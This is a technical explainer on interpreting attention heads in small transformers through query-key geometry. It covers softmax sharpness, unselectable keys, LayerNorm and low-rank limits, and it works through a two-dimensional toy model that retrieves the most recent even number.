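# Interpreting attention patterns geometrically in small transformer models

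## Attention heads, queries and keys

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all of today's large language models, work on sequences of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single symbols. Most of a transformer's computation treats each position in the sequence separately, and only the attention heads move information between positions. Every position has a query vector and a key vector, which a head uses to weight earlier positions. The larger the dot product between one position's query and an earlier position's key, the more the head draws on that earlier position.

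Queries and keys are points in a space, so an analyst can plot them. In a small transformer, the plot often shows enough structure, such as clusters of queries and keys, to explain why the head attends to particular positions. This kind of analysis is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the computations inside trained networks. Small models are appealing because an analyst can check every step by hand. It is harder to tell whether these explanations carry over to larger models, and researchers have only partial answers so far.

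### One token through one layer

A sensible next token after "keep this in" is "mind", but "in" alone hardly suggests it. To predict "mind", a one-layer transformer needs information from "keep", two positions back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses phrases like this to show what a single head can do, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from that paper.

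The model starts by looking up two vectors for each position $i$, a token embedding $t_i$ and a position embedding $p_i$, and adds them:

$$x_i = t_i + p_i$$

The sum is the opening state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. From it the head computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

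Training sets the three weight matrices, which then stay the same for every position and input. The query represents what a position looks for, the key what it offers as a match, and the value what it passes on, though "looks for" and "attends to" are only shorthand for the arithmetic. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, compares this to a database. A database returns the one value whose key equals the query, whereas a head returns a blend of all the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query.

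The measure of a match is the score, where $d$ is the head dimension, the number of coordinates in a query or key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, also introduced the divisor. Dot products tend to grow with the number of coordinates, and without the divisor this kind of attention did worse than another method when the vectors had many coordinates. Some interpretability papers, including Elhage and colleagues', leave it out. Because the divisor is constant, it can be absorbed into the weights, but comparing scores between papers requires checking whether each one includes it.

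A model that predicts the next token must not see the tokens to come. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity. The softmax then turns the remaining scores into attention weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} \quad (j \le i)$$

Suppose the query at "in" scores 3 against the key of "keep", 1 against "this" and 0 against "in" itself. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. A score two points above the next highest is enough to give "keep" most of the attention. The full table of weights, with one row per query and one column per key, is the head's attention pattern on that input.

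The head now mixes the values in those proportions, passes the mixture through an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream:

$$x_i' = x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The vector at "in" now includes a contribution that comes mostly from "keep". If a layer has several heads, each runs this computation with its own matrices and adds its own output. A feed-forward network usually follows, which processes each position separately and adds its result to the vector there. Toy models without one are called "attention-only". A last matrix converts the final vector at "in" into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts those numbers into probabilities. If training has gone well, "mind" gets one of the higher probabilities.

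Most real transformers also normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. That step complicates the algebra somewhat without altering the plan.

### The query-key matrix

Queries and keys are intermediate results, and one can write the score without them. Substituting their definitions gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The product $W_{QK}$, called the query-key matrix, determines the score a head gives to the residual-stream vectors at any two positions. If the model encodes position by rotating its queries and keys, the score also depends on the angle between the two rotations. The matrix is generally not symmetric, so the score from "in" to "keep" can be high while the score from "keep" to "in" is low. Researchers work with the product rather than its factors. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026),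 which breaks weight matrices into simpler components, pairs the components of $W_Q$ with those of $W_K$ to study the product.

Elhage and colleagues typically used 12 heads of dimension 64, so the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each query-key matrix is 768 by 768. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) points out that the rank of this matrix cannot exceed the head dimension. Each head therefore compares positions along at most 64 directions, and information in the residual stream's other directions does not affect where the head attends.

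Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the attention scores unchanged, and so does rotating both sets together. More generally, applying any invertible matrix to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys leaves the query-key matrix unchanged. So in a plot of query-key space, the space in which the head compares queries and keys, the axes have no meaning of their own. The distance between a query and a key has no meaning of its own either, so an interpretation has to account for the scores.

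In a one-layer model, multiplying the query-key matrix by the token embeddings on both sides gives a table with one score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Position aside, this table fully describes the head's preferences. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries, which makes it nearly useless to a human reader. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to having a large database and knowing how to query it. Nothing about the database is mysterious, but nobody can hold its contents in mind. Geometry is one way to compress the table. If the queries fall into a few groups and the keys into a few others, a few statements about these groups can summarize billions of separate scores.

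### Where a head looks and what it copies

In the formulas above, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the attention weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only the information that the head copies using those weights. Elhage and colleagues concluded that which tokens a head attends to is completely separable from what it copies from them, and they named these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

They support this with a thought experiment in which an analyst runs an attention-only model once and records every head's attention pattern, then runs it again using the recorded patterns instead of computing them. Normalisation aside, the second run involves only addition and multiplication by fixed matrices, so the output is a linear function of the input tokens. Since all the non-linearity is in the patterns, an analyst can study how they arise separately from what the heads do with them.

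The separation also causes mistakes in the model's predictions. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The queries of "in" and "at" both match the key of "keep". But the value of "keep" is the same for both queries, so it has to promote "mind" and "bay" together. The head therefore also mistakenly raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this type in their one-layer models. These errors give the geometric approach some support, since they suggest that the split describes a real constraint on the trained models.

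An account of queries and keys covers only half of a head. A head can put most of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, and then it moves almost no information. The split between the two halves also holds only within a single head. In a model with more than one layer, the output of an earlier head can become part of the queries and keys of a later one.

### Geometric explanations and heatmaps

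Researchers usually inspect a head by drawing its attention pattern as a heatmap, with darker cells for larger weights. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) treats this as sufficient. It describes the attention pattern as already legible, because one can plot it and read it directly, and the value side as the opaque half that needs work.

That is true of a single input. A heatmap for "keep this in" shows that the head put 0.844 of its attention on "keep". It doesn't explain why, or show what the head would do if "keep" were ten positions back or replaced by "hold". Elhage and colleagues warn that patterns on one piece of text cannot support much confidence about a head in general. Collecting more heatmaps only partly solves this. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model whose tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1"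 and "776". In many examples, the head attended from the last three digits back to the "1", which suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, strong attention stopped at 1986. Neither the heatmaps nor an analysis of which features drove the scores on individual examples had revealed a limit.

A geometric explanation claims that the positions of a head's queries and keys account for its attention pattern, and it must be specific enough to predict the pattern on new inputs. For the example above, the explanation might be that the queries of "in" and "at" point in a direction along which the key of "keep" lies far out and the keys of ordinary words do not. It would then predict that either preposition attends mainly to an earlier "keep", whatever words come between them. One can test this on new sentences, and a sentence in which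 "in" attends mainly to some other word despite an earlier "keep" counts against the explanation. That sentence could still fit a looser description, such as "the head links verbs to their prepositions".

In a fixed prompt, changing 1986 to 1987 alters none of the vectors before the last three digits, because the causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting earlier ones. The cause of the drop in the years head's attention must therefore lie in the query or key of the three-digit suffix itself. A more precise geometric explanation would have to specify where those vectors lie for suffixes up to 986 and how the vectors for later suffixes differ. Weights can support such general claims in a way that attention patterns cannot. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (2026) argues that analyzing weights can reveal properties of the whole model without relying on any particular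 input.

A separate, older dispute concerns whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how early studies took a large attention weight as a sign that the token mattered to the decision. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could yield the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little. Wiegreffe and Pinter then distinguished explanations that look sensible to people from explanations that are faithful to what the model does. Kadem and Zheng conclude that pictures of attention are good for generating hypotheses, but that causal claims need intervention, such as switching a head off. This also applies to geometric explanations, since a correct account of why "in" attends to "keep" does not establish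 whether the prediction of "mind" depends on that attention.

### What counts as a small model

"Small" models here have one to a few layers with few heads each, and are trained on a synthetic task or simple text. The smallest have a single layer and a single head. *QUEST* (2026), which proposes a modified form of attention, includes a model with 20-dimensional embeddings on a ten-way classification task, and restricts it to one head to make the queries and keys easier to interpret. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, reduce the queries and keys to two coordinates, so they can be plotted on a page without losing information. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) analyses two heads in one layer.

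The models of Elhage and colleagues learned from ordinary text and had at most two layers, but their heads had 64 dimensions or more. They are tiny compared with GPT-3, which has 96 layers, but their queries have too many dimensions to plot directly. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) studies models near the upper end of the small range, with four, six or eight layers, that read text one character at a time. At that size, it tracks summary statistics, such as how many dimensions the queries and keys effectively occupy.

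The analysis follows the same order whatever the size. The analyst first runs the model on many inputs, or on every combination of token and position if there are few enough, and plots the head's queries and keys on common axes. The analyst then names the groups that appear, by token, by position or by some property of the context. These names are still guesses. When the plot shows only some of the dimensions, groups that look separate may make no difference to the attention scores, so Luger and colleagues treat their own plots as a source of hypotheses.

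The analyst then tests the guess by predicting attention on inputs that weren't used to form it and by intervening on the model. Finally, the analyst judges how far the result generalizes to other inputs, to the same model retrained from a different random start, and to models with more layers. This last step is easy to neglect when the picture is clear. Mahajne and Moldwin could follow every step of their model's attention by eye, but they still list training only one model, from one random seed, as a limitation.

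## How dot products select among keys

### Level lines

One can write the score of a query $q$ and a key $k$ in terms of their lengths and the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\lVert q \rVert}{\sqrt{d}} \, \lVert k \rVert \cos\theta$$

The factor $\lVert k \rVert \cos\theta$ is how far the key extends in the query's direction. Moving the key at right angles to the query doesn't change that distance, so the score stays the same. In two dimensions, all keys with the same score lie on a straight line perpendicular to the query. Different scores give parallel lines, and the key furthest in the query's direction gets the most attention. In three dimensions the lines become planes, and in higher dimensions, hyperplanes.

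Suppose the query is (2, 1) and there are four keys. The scores below are the query's dot products with each key, divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and the weights are the softmax of those scores.

| Key | Coordinates | Distance from query | Dot product | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | (4, 0) | 2.24 | 8 | 5.66 | 0.805 |
| $k_2$ | (2, 1) | 0 | 5 | 3.54 | 0.097 |
| $k_3$ | (1, 3) | 2.24 | 5 | 3.54 | 0.097 |
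| $k_4$ | (−1, 1) | 3.00 | −1 | −0.71 | 0.001 |

The key $k_2$ is equal to the query but receives less than a tenth of the attention. $k_3$ receives the same amount as $k_2$, because the two keys differ by (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to the query. Most of the attention goes to $k_1$, which is further from the query but has a larger component along the query's direction.

The relation between score and distance is

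$$q \cdot k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert k \rVert^2 - \lVert q - k \rVert^2\right)$$

The dot product of a query q and a key k can be written as q · k = ½(|q|² + |k|² − |q − k|²). The |q|² term is the same for every key, so a key's dot product is larger if the key is closer to the query or longer. If all keys have the same length, the nearest one has the largest dot product. Otherwise, a long key can have a larger dot product than a nearer, shorter one.

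*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (Su and Liu, 2026) describes the map from queries to winning keys. For a fixed set of keys, this map is a power diagram, which divides the plane into regions by nearest point but gives each point a weight that shifts its region's boundaries. Here the weight is the key's squared length. Since stretching a query never changes the order of its scores, each region is a wedge with its tip at the origin. In the example, the wedge for $k_1$ spans about 146 degrees, the one for $k_4$ 124 degrees and the one for $k_3$ 90 degrees, while $k_2$ has no wedge. The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it affects only how much attention the winner gets.

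Adding the same vector to every key does not change the attention weights. For any one query, all scores rise or fall by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, use this cancellation to justify leaving some constant offsets out of their equations. Readers of a plot can therefore infer little about how much attention a key receives from its angle to the query alone. A key that points away from the query can still receive the most attention if every other key has an even lower score.

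### Query length and sharpness

The winner's weight depends only on how far the other scores fall short of its own. If rival $j$ trails by $\Delta_j$, then

$$A_{\text{winner}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j}}$$

In the example, the three rivals trail by 2.12, 2.12 and 6.36. Doubling the query to (4, 2) doubles every score and therefore every shortfall:

| Query | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ | $k_4$ |
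|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.577 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.024 |
| (2, 1) | 0.805 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.001 |
| (4, 2) | 0.972 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

A query of length zero would give each key exactly a quarter of the attention. The query's direction determines which key gets the most attention, and its length determines how strongly attention concentrates on that key. As the query lengthens in a fixed direction, the nearest key changes from $k_2$ at (2, 1) to $k_1$ at (4, 2), but the same key still gets the most attention.

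Physicists and machine-learning researchers describe the same effect with a temperature, a number that divides all the scores before the softmax. Doubling the query is equivalent to halving the temperature. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which studies an image model, writes the formula above with a temperature and proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the head's output approaches the value vector of the highest-scoring key. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) adds that lowering the temperature always makes the attention weights less evenly spread, as measured by their entropy.

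Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Norm×Direction*, looked for this effect in a Swin Transformer trained to process photographs. Longer queries went with much lower entropy, but key length had no consistent effect. The formula suggests this is because a longer query magnifies every difference between scores, while lengthening a key changes only that key's score. The score rises if the key points along the query and falls if it points away.

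The axes and scale of query-key space are arbitrary, so a query length of 4 means nothing by itself. The lengths of two queries from the same head can be compared when the queries point in the same direction, because any change of axes that preserves the scores also preserves the ratio of those lengths.

### When a cluster selects a key

*Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin, 2026) proves two lemmas that give conditions under which all the queries in a tight group select the same key. The paper is mainly about running transformers on simple hardware.

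The first lemma concerns a single query. Sort its $N$ scores from highest to lowest, and let $\Delta_r$ be the gap between the $r$-th score and the next one down. When $r = 1$, this is the score gap between the selected key and its best rival. Then

$$\text{attention outside the top } r \text{ keys} \;\le\; \frac{N-r}{r}\, e^{-\Delta_r}$$

Each of the top $r$ keys adds at least $e^{s_{(r)}}$ to the softmax's denominator, where $s_{(r)}$ is the $r$-th highest score, so the denominator is at least $r\,e^{s_{(r)}}$. Each of the other $N-r$ keys adds at most $e^{s_{(r+1)}}$, so together they add at most $(N-r)\,e^{s_{(r+1)}}$. Dividing the second total by the first gives the bound.

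When the top key scores 5 above the closest of seven other keys, those seven together get at most $7e^{-5}$, or 4.7%, of the attention. This bound is close to exact when all seven score exactly 5 below the top key, in which case they get 4.5%. It is looser when some of them score much lower. For the query (2, 1) above, the bound is 36%, while the keys below the top one get 19.5%.

The bound multiplies the number of rival keys by an exponential function of the gap, so with ten times as many rivals, the gap only has to grow by 2.3 to keep the bound the same. Training can widen the gap by lengthening the queries or moving the keys apart, although attention still tends to spread out over long contexts.

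Some heads spread their attention over several keys. Salishev and colleagues measured attention in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, on passages of 128 tokens. On average, 44% of the attention fell outside the top key, 20.5% outside the top four and 6.2% outside the top 16. For a typical head in that model, a good geometric explanation would have to explain both why a small set of keys gets most of the attention and how the attention divides among them.

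The second lemma extends the result to a cluster. Suppose a query lies within distance $\rho$ of a point $c$, and its gap satisfies

$$\Delta_r > \frac{2\rho \,\max_j \lVert k_j \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Then a query at $c$ would have the same top $r$ keys. Moving a query by $\rho$ changes its dot product with a key by at most $\rho$ times the key's length. In the worst case, a selected key's score falls by that amount divided by $\sqrt{d}$ and an unselected key's score rises by the same amount, hence the factor of 2. If the gap between their scores is larger than this combined change, the unselected key cannot outscore the selected one. All queries around $c$ that satisfy the condition therefore share the same top $r$ keys.

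The argument also works outwards from $c$, so an analyst can measure the gap once, at the centre of a cluster. In the four-key example, the gap at (2, 1) is 2.12 and the longest key has length 4, so the lemma guarantees that $k_1$ scores highest for every query within 0.375 of (2, 1). The true radius is 0.71, the distance to the line beyond which $k_3$ scores highest. The guaranteed radius is smaller because it uses the length of the longest key. Replacing $2\max_j \lVert k_j \rVert$ with the distance between $k_1$ and each other key in turn gives the true radius here.

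The two lemmas can also be used together. The gap can shrink by at most 0.57 within a cluster of radius 0.1 around (2, 1), so every query in the cluster has a gap of at least 1.55. The first lemma then limits how much attention each query can give to the losing keys.

If two keys lie within distance $\epsilon$ of each other, their scores for a query $q$ differ by at most $\lVert q \rVert \epsilon / \sqrt{d}$. A query that selects a tight cluster of four keys therefore gives each about a quarter of the attention. The head can pick out one of the four only if the keys differ at least slightly and the query is long enough to magnify that difference in the scores.

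Salishev and colleagues tested how far query clusters determine attention in trained models. They grouped each head's queries around 32 centres, then replaced each query's top keys with those of its centre. In DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier, the replacement keys received 83% to 95% as much attention as the query's own top keys. In the last layer, where the queries were most clustered, they received 99% as much.

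The queries of Pythia-70M formed even tighter clusters, but queries in the same cluster attended to different keys. Restricting each query to 32 borrowed keys raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9%, while restricting it to its own top 32 keys raised perplexity by less than 1%. The second lemma guarantees shared keys when its condition holds, so the condition must have failed for many of these queries. A cluster that looks tight in a plot may still be too wide, relative to the gap between the scores, to meet that condition.

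### Keys that can never win

In the four-key example, $k_2$ has no wedge because it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three keys:

$$k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}k_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}k_3 + \tfrac{1}{4}k_4$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with any query shows that the score of $k_2$ is always the same weighted average of the other three scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so $k_2$ can never outscore all three other keys.

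In two dimensions, the convex hull of a set of points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. In *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) state the general theorem that, for every non-zero query, a key in the interior of the convex hull of the other keys scores below at least one of them. They call such keys "unselectable".

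A simpler case is the key (0, 0) among (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2). Its score is always 0. The other three keys sum to zero, so their scores do too, and at least one is positive unless all three are 0. The key at the origin can still receive some attention, but at most a quarter, when all four scores are equal.

This lets an analyst make a prediction from the keys alone. The prediction also holds after a change of axes, because any invertible matrix applied to the keys transforms their hull in the same way. But only the keys present in a given context determine the relevant hull. If $k_3$ is absent, $k_2$ is no longer inside the hull, and the query (1, 3) selects it with a dot product of 5, against 4 for $k_1$ and 2 for $k_4$. A key in the middle of a plot of the whole vocabulary may therefore have the largest dot product in many actual sentences.

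The normalisation step before each attention layer can prevent keys from being unselectable. A common form, layer normalisation (LayerNorm), subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and then divides by their standard deviation. Brody and colleagues describe both steps geometrically, leaving aside the learned adjustments that usually follow. The subtraction projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), and the division scales it to a fixed length, the square root of its number of coordinates. All the vectors then lie on a sphere, so none lies inside the hull of the others, and a query pointing straight at one of them gives it the highest score.

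Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with eight-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia, with and without scaling. No keys were unselectable with scaling, but without it, between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer were, and the model's loss was higher.

The projection step helps a query attend to all keys equally. Every normalised vector is perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), so a query in that direction gives them all a score of zero. Brody and colleagues trained a one-head model to output the most frequent token in a sequence, a task that equal attention solves. The model learned queries close to that direction. A version without the projection also learned the task, but needed three times as many training steps.

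The first result may not hold in a plot of queries and keys, because Brody and colleagues use "key" to mean the normalised residual-stream vector before the key matrix acts on it. In most heads, that matrix maps hundreds of dimensions to far fewer, which can move points from the surface of a sphere into the interior of the hull, just as many points on a globe's surface fall in the middle of its shadow. LayerNorm therefore guarantees that each vector has a direction in the residual stream that would select it, but the head may be unable to produce a query in that direction.

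Menary and colleagues study an alternative that normalises queries, keys and values after their matrices are applied. If the normalisation only rescales the vectors, the keys lie on a sphere, and the key nearest the query's direction gets the most attention. With this alternative, their models for adding numbers did about as well on familiar kinds of problem but worse on unfamiliar ones.

They tried it because the usual order makes key and query lengths depend on irrelevant information. LayerNorm fixes the length of the whole residual-stream vector, so if one part of the vector grows, every other part shrinks, including the part that a given head reads. To estimate the risk, they changed the lengths by up to about 10% in trained models, and attention moved to a different token in about 1% of cases. A wide gap between dot products protects against this. In the four-key example, shortening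 $k_1$ by 10% and lengthening $k_3$ by 10% leaves dot products of 7.2 and 5.5, so $k_1$ still gets the most attention.

Brody and colleagues found that these effects matter mainly in small models. With more dimensions, a key is less likely to fall inside the convex hull of the others. In two dimensions, LayerNorm would destroy almost all the information, because it turns every vector with unequal coordinates into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Mahajne and Moldwin's two-dimensional model doesn't use LayerNorm, so its keys can differ in length and some can be unselectable.

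### How many keys fit in two dimensions

Any key on a circle can be selected, however many there are, but making the selection sharp is difficult. Suppose $N$ keys are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and a query points at one of them. If the chosen key scores $s$, each of its two neighbours scores $s\cos(2\pi/N)$, which gets closer to $s$ as $N$ grows. The table shows what it takes to give the chosen key 90% of the attention.

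| Keys on the circle | Neighbour's score relative to the winner's | Score needed | Query length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 71% | 9.9 | 14.0 |
| 16 | 92% | 38 | 53.7 |
| 32 | 98% | 150 | 213 |

The query length is the score times $\sqrt{2}$, since a two-dimensional head divides its dot products by that number. Doubling the number of keys, $N$, roughly quadruples the score needed, because the gap between the matching key's score and its neighbours' scores shrinks roughly as $1/N^2$. With eight or more keys, nearly all of the remaining 10% of attention goes to the two neighbours, so the order of the keys around the circle predicts which ones the head will confuse.

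Long queries require large weights, particularly when normalisation fixes the length of the query matrix's input vectors. Two dimensions impose no strict limit on the number of keys, but each additional key requires longer queries, and so larger weights.

The calculation counts only keys that compete in the same context. Mahajne and Moldwin's model has 96 possible keys, one for each of its 12 tokens at each of 8 positions. It reads at most eight tokens at a time, so each query is compared with at most eight of those keys. A head also doesn't need to separate keys that it can treat the same way in its task.

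With more dimensions, the same number of keys can be spaced at larger angles. In four dimensions, eight keys can point in both directions along each axis. The highest-scoring key is then at right angles or opposite to every other key, and a score of 4.0 is enough to give it a 90% weight, compared with 9.9 on the circle. In eight dimensions, 16 keys can be arranged the same way, and the score needed is 4.8 instead of 38. Even with the larger divisor, the queries can be shorter than on the circle, with lengths of 8.0 in four dimensions and 13.7 in eight.

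Nearly perpendicular keys are enough for a query to pick out its target, and a space can hold many more of them than exactly perpendicular ones. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) builds keys by choosing each of their $d$ coordinates at random as +1 or −1, and gives each query the same coordinates as its target. The dot product of a query with its target is then $d$. With any other key, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the dot product is typically about $\sqrt{d}$ in size. The match therefore stands out more as $d$ grows, and the number of dimensions needed to separate $m$ keys grows only logarithmically with $m$.

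With 64 dimensions, for example, the target's score is $64/8 = 8$, while the other keys have positive or negative scores of around 1. Among 1,000 such keys, the target would get about 64% of the attention on average. Doubling the query's length would raise that above 99%. With 1,000 keys on a circle, the target would need a score of about 146,000 to get 90% of the attention.

Adler's simplest construction assumes that every item has its own dimension in the residual stream. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the token vectors overlap, which adds noise to the scores. Adler proves that in this case the total number of key dimensions across a layer's heads must grow roughly in proportion to the number of query-key relations divided by the width of the residual stream. Splitting a fixed number of key dimensions among several heads can then help even if each query has only one target,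 because each head handles fewer relations, with less interference.

### The low-rank bottleneck

The circle calculation is about picking one winner. A head may also need to produce a particular mixture of weights, and here the number of dimensions does impose a strict limit. Take four keys at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), with attention weights $A_1$ to $A_4$ in that order. The first and third keys sum to zero, and so do the second and fourth, so for any query the two pairs have equal total scores. Exponentiating gives

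$$A_1 A_3 = A_2 A_4$$

So no query can give 45% of the attention to each of the first and third keys and 5% to each of the other two. The head needs a third dimension to score both of these opposite keys above the others.

*Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun et al., 2020) proves that a head's dimension can limit which attention patterns it can produce. The result applies to a head whose inputs, queries and keys all have $d$ dimensions, on a sequence of $n$ tokens. If $d \ge n$ and the input vectors are linearly independent, then for any attention pattern with positive weights there are query and key matrices that produce it exactly. If $d < n$, there are inputs and patterns for which no choice of matrices works.

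When the inputs are linearly independent, one can construct query and key matrices that give each query-key pair any chosen score. If each score is the logarithm of the desired attention weight, up to a constant factor, the softmax returns that weight.

A counterexample proves the second half. Let $d = 1$ and $n = 2$, with the numbers 1 and 0 as input vectors. The second token's query is 0 whatever the weights, so both of its scores are 0 and it splits its attention evenly. No choice of weights can make it give 75% of its attention to one token and 25% to the other.

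The theorem still allows a head to select any token even when the head has fewer dimensions than there are tokens. For example, every key on a circle can have the largest dot product with some query. Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, study patterns in which each token attends to only a few others and receives attention from only a few. They prove that, for a given precision, a head dimension that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length is enough. The same weight matrices can produce every such pattern, given suitable input vectors.

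The constants in their formula are very large, however. For 1,024 tokens with one target each, the formula requires more than 12,000 dimensions to keep every other token below 1% of the target's weight. The result is therefore useful for estimating how the required dimension grows, but not for predicting the size of an actual head.

The evidence that the bottleneck harms trained models depends on the task. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared versions of BERT-Large, a 24-layer language model, with the same total size but different numbers of heads. Going from 8 heads to 32 reduced the head dimension from 128 to 32, while the sequence length was 128 for most of training. The score on a question-answering test fell only from 90.9 to 90.5. Other effects of having more heads may have offset some of the loss.

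*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports a much larger effect on in-context regression, in which a model estimates a function's value at a new point from examples in its input. Transformers of several sizes failed unless the head dimension was close to the number of input coordinates. A natural score for comparing two points uses all their coordinates, and a head with fewer dimensions has to ignore some of the directions in which the points differ.

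## Reading a transformer with two-dimensional queries and keys

Mahajne and Moldwin built a transformer whose embeddings and residual stream are two-dimensional, like its queries and keys, so every step from the input tokens to the prediction can be plotted on a plane.

### The task and the model

The model reads sequences made from 12 tokens, which are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the symbol "+". After a "+", the next token must be the most recent even number, so 5 3 8 7 + continues with 8. Any token may follow a number, so there the model can do no better than learn how common each token is.

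To answer correctly after "+", the model needs information from an earlier position, and which position depends on the sequence. Only the attention head can retrieve it. The head has to attend more to even numbers than to odd ones, and more to later even numbers than to earlier ones.

The transformer has one layer with one head, and it reads at most eight tokens at a time. Its token and position embeddings are learned, and its query, key and value matrices are 2 × 2. The head's output goes into the residual stream without an output matrix. A feed-forward network with 32 hidden units follows, then a linear layer that scores the 12 possible next tokens. The model has about 250 trained numbers, of which 48 determine every attention pattern: 24 for the tokens, 16 for the positions and 8 in the query and key matrices.

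The training data were 2,000 sequences of 20 to 50 tokens. When the rule left the choice open, the generator picked "+" with probability 0.3 and otherwise one of the eleven numbers at random. Training ran for 20,000 steps and took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop.

Most tokens are random, so the model's loss can never reach zero. Mahajne and Moldwin therefore tracked the rule error, the share of "+" tokens after which the model's top prediction is wrong. It stayed near 90% for about 7,500 steps and then fell to near 0. Random guessing would be wrong 92% of the time among all 12 tokens and 83% among the six even numbers, so the model did about as badly as chance for more than a third of training. Its loss was already falling in that period, as it learned the token frequencies and began to treat "+" differently from the numbers.

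An average error near 0 is weak evidence about the hardest cases, because they are rare. Under the generator's probabilities, the last even number comes directly before the "+" in 68% of cases and two positions before it in another 22%. It is seven positions back, the furthest the window allows, for only about one "+" in 1,400. A head that always failed at that distance would barely affect the average.

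### From embeddings to scores

In the plot of the token embeddings, the six even numbers are spread out at the top, the five odd numbers are bunched together in the centre, and "+" is far from both. This spacing fits the task, because the model has to output one particular even number and so must keep 4 and 6 apart. It never has to retrieve a particular odd number, so placing 3 and 7 almost at the same point does little harm.

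The position embeddings form a column, in order from position 0 at the bottom to position 7 at the top. The model adds the token and position embeddings, so each token becomes a column of eight points, one for each position. These columns are short compared with the spread of the tokens, so the even numbers, the odd numbers and "+" remain separate groups.

The next plot shows all 96 queries and 96 keys on the same axes. The eight "+" queries form a tight line, well away from the number queries. The keys of the even numbers lie towards the "+" queries, while those of the odd numbers lie far from them. Of each even number's eight keys, those for later positions are nearer to the "+" queries.

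Mahajne and Moldwin shade the plane by each point's dot product with the query of the "+" at position 5. The bands of equal shade run perpendicular to the query, and the highest-scoring keys belong to even numbers at position 7. But the causal mask rules out positions 6 and 7, and the "+" occupies position 5, so the best available key is that of an even number at position 4.

The head scores later positions above earlier ones, and the mask removes the positions after the query, so the most recent remaining position gets the highest score. The head therefore doesn't need to measure how far back a number is.

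The dot products show the same preferences numerically. They are arranged in grids, one for each key token, with a row for every position of the "+" and a column for every position of the key. The values are consistently higher in the grids for even numbers than in those for odd numbers, and they rise towards the later columns.

These plots also suggest why two dimensions are enough. In the embedding plane, even numbers lie above odd ones and later positions lie above earlier ones, so a score that increases roughly with height favours even numbers and later positions. Moving sideways doesn't change the score, so the model can use that direction to keep the even numbers apart from one another, and the value matrix can pass on the differences. The "+" token can attend to itself, but its embedding is low in the plane, which probably keeps its key from scoring highly.

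### The output regions

The feed-forward network and the final layer turn any point in the plane into probabilities for the next token. Mahajne and Moldwin map these probabilities across the plane. In the upper half, no number is strongly favoured and "+" is the most likely token, which matches its frequency in the data. The lower half divides into six zones, one for each even number, in which that number has nearly all the probability.

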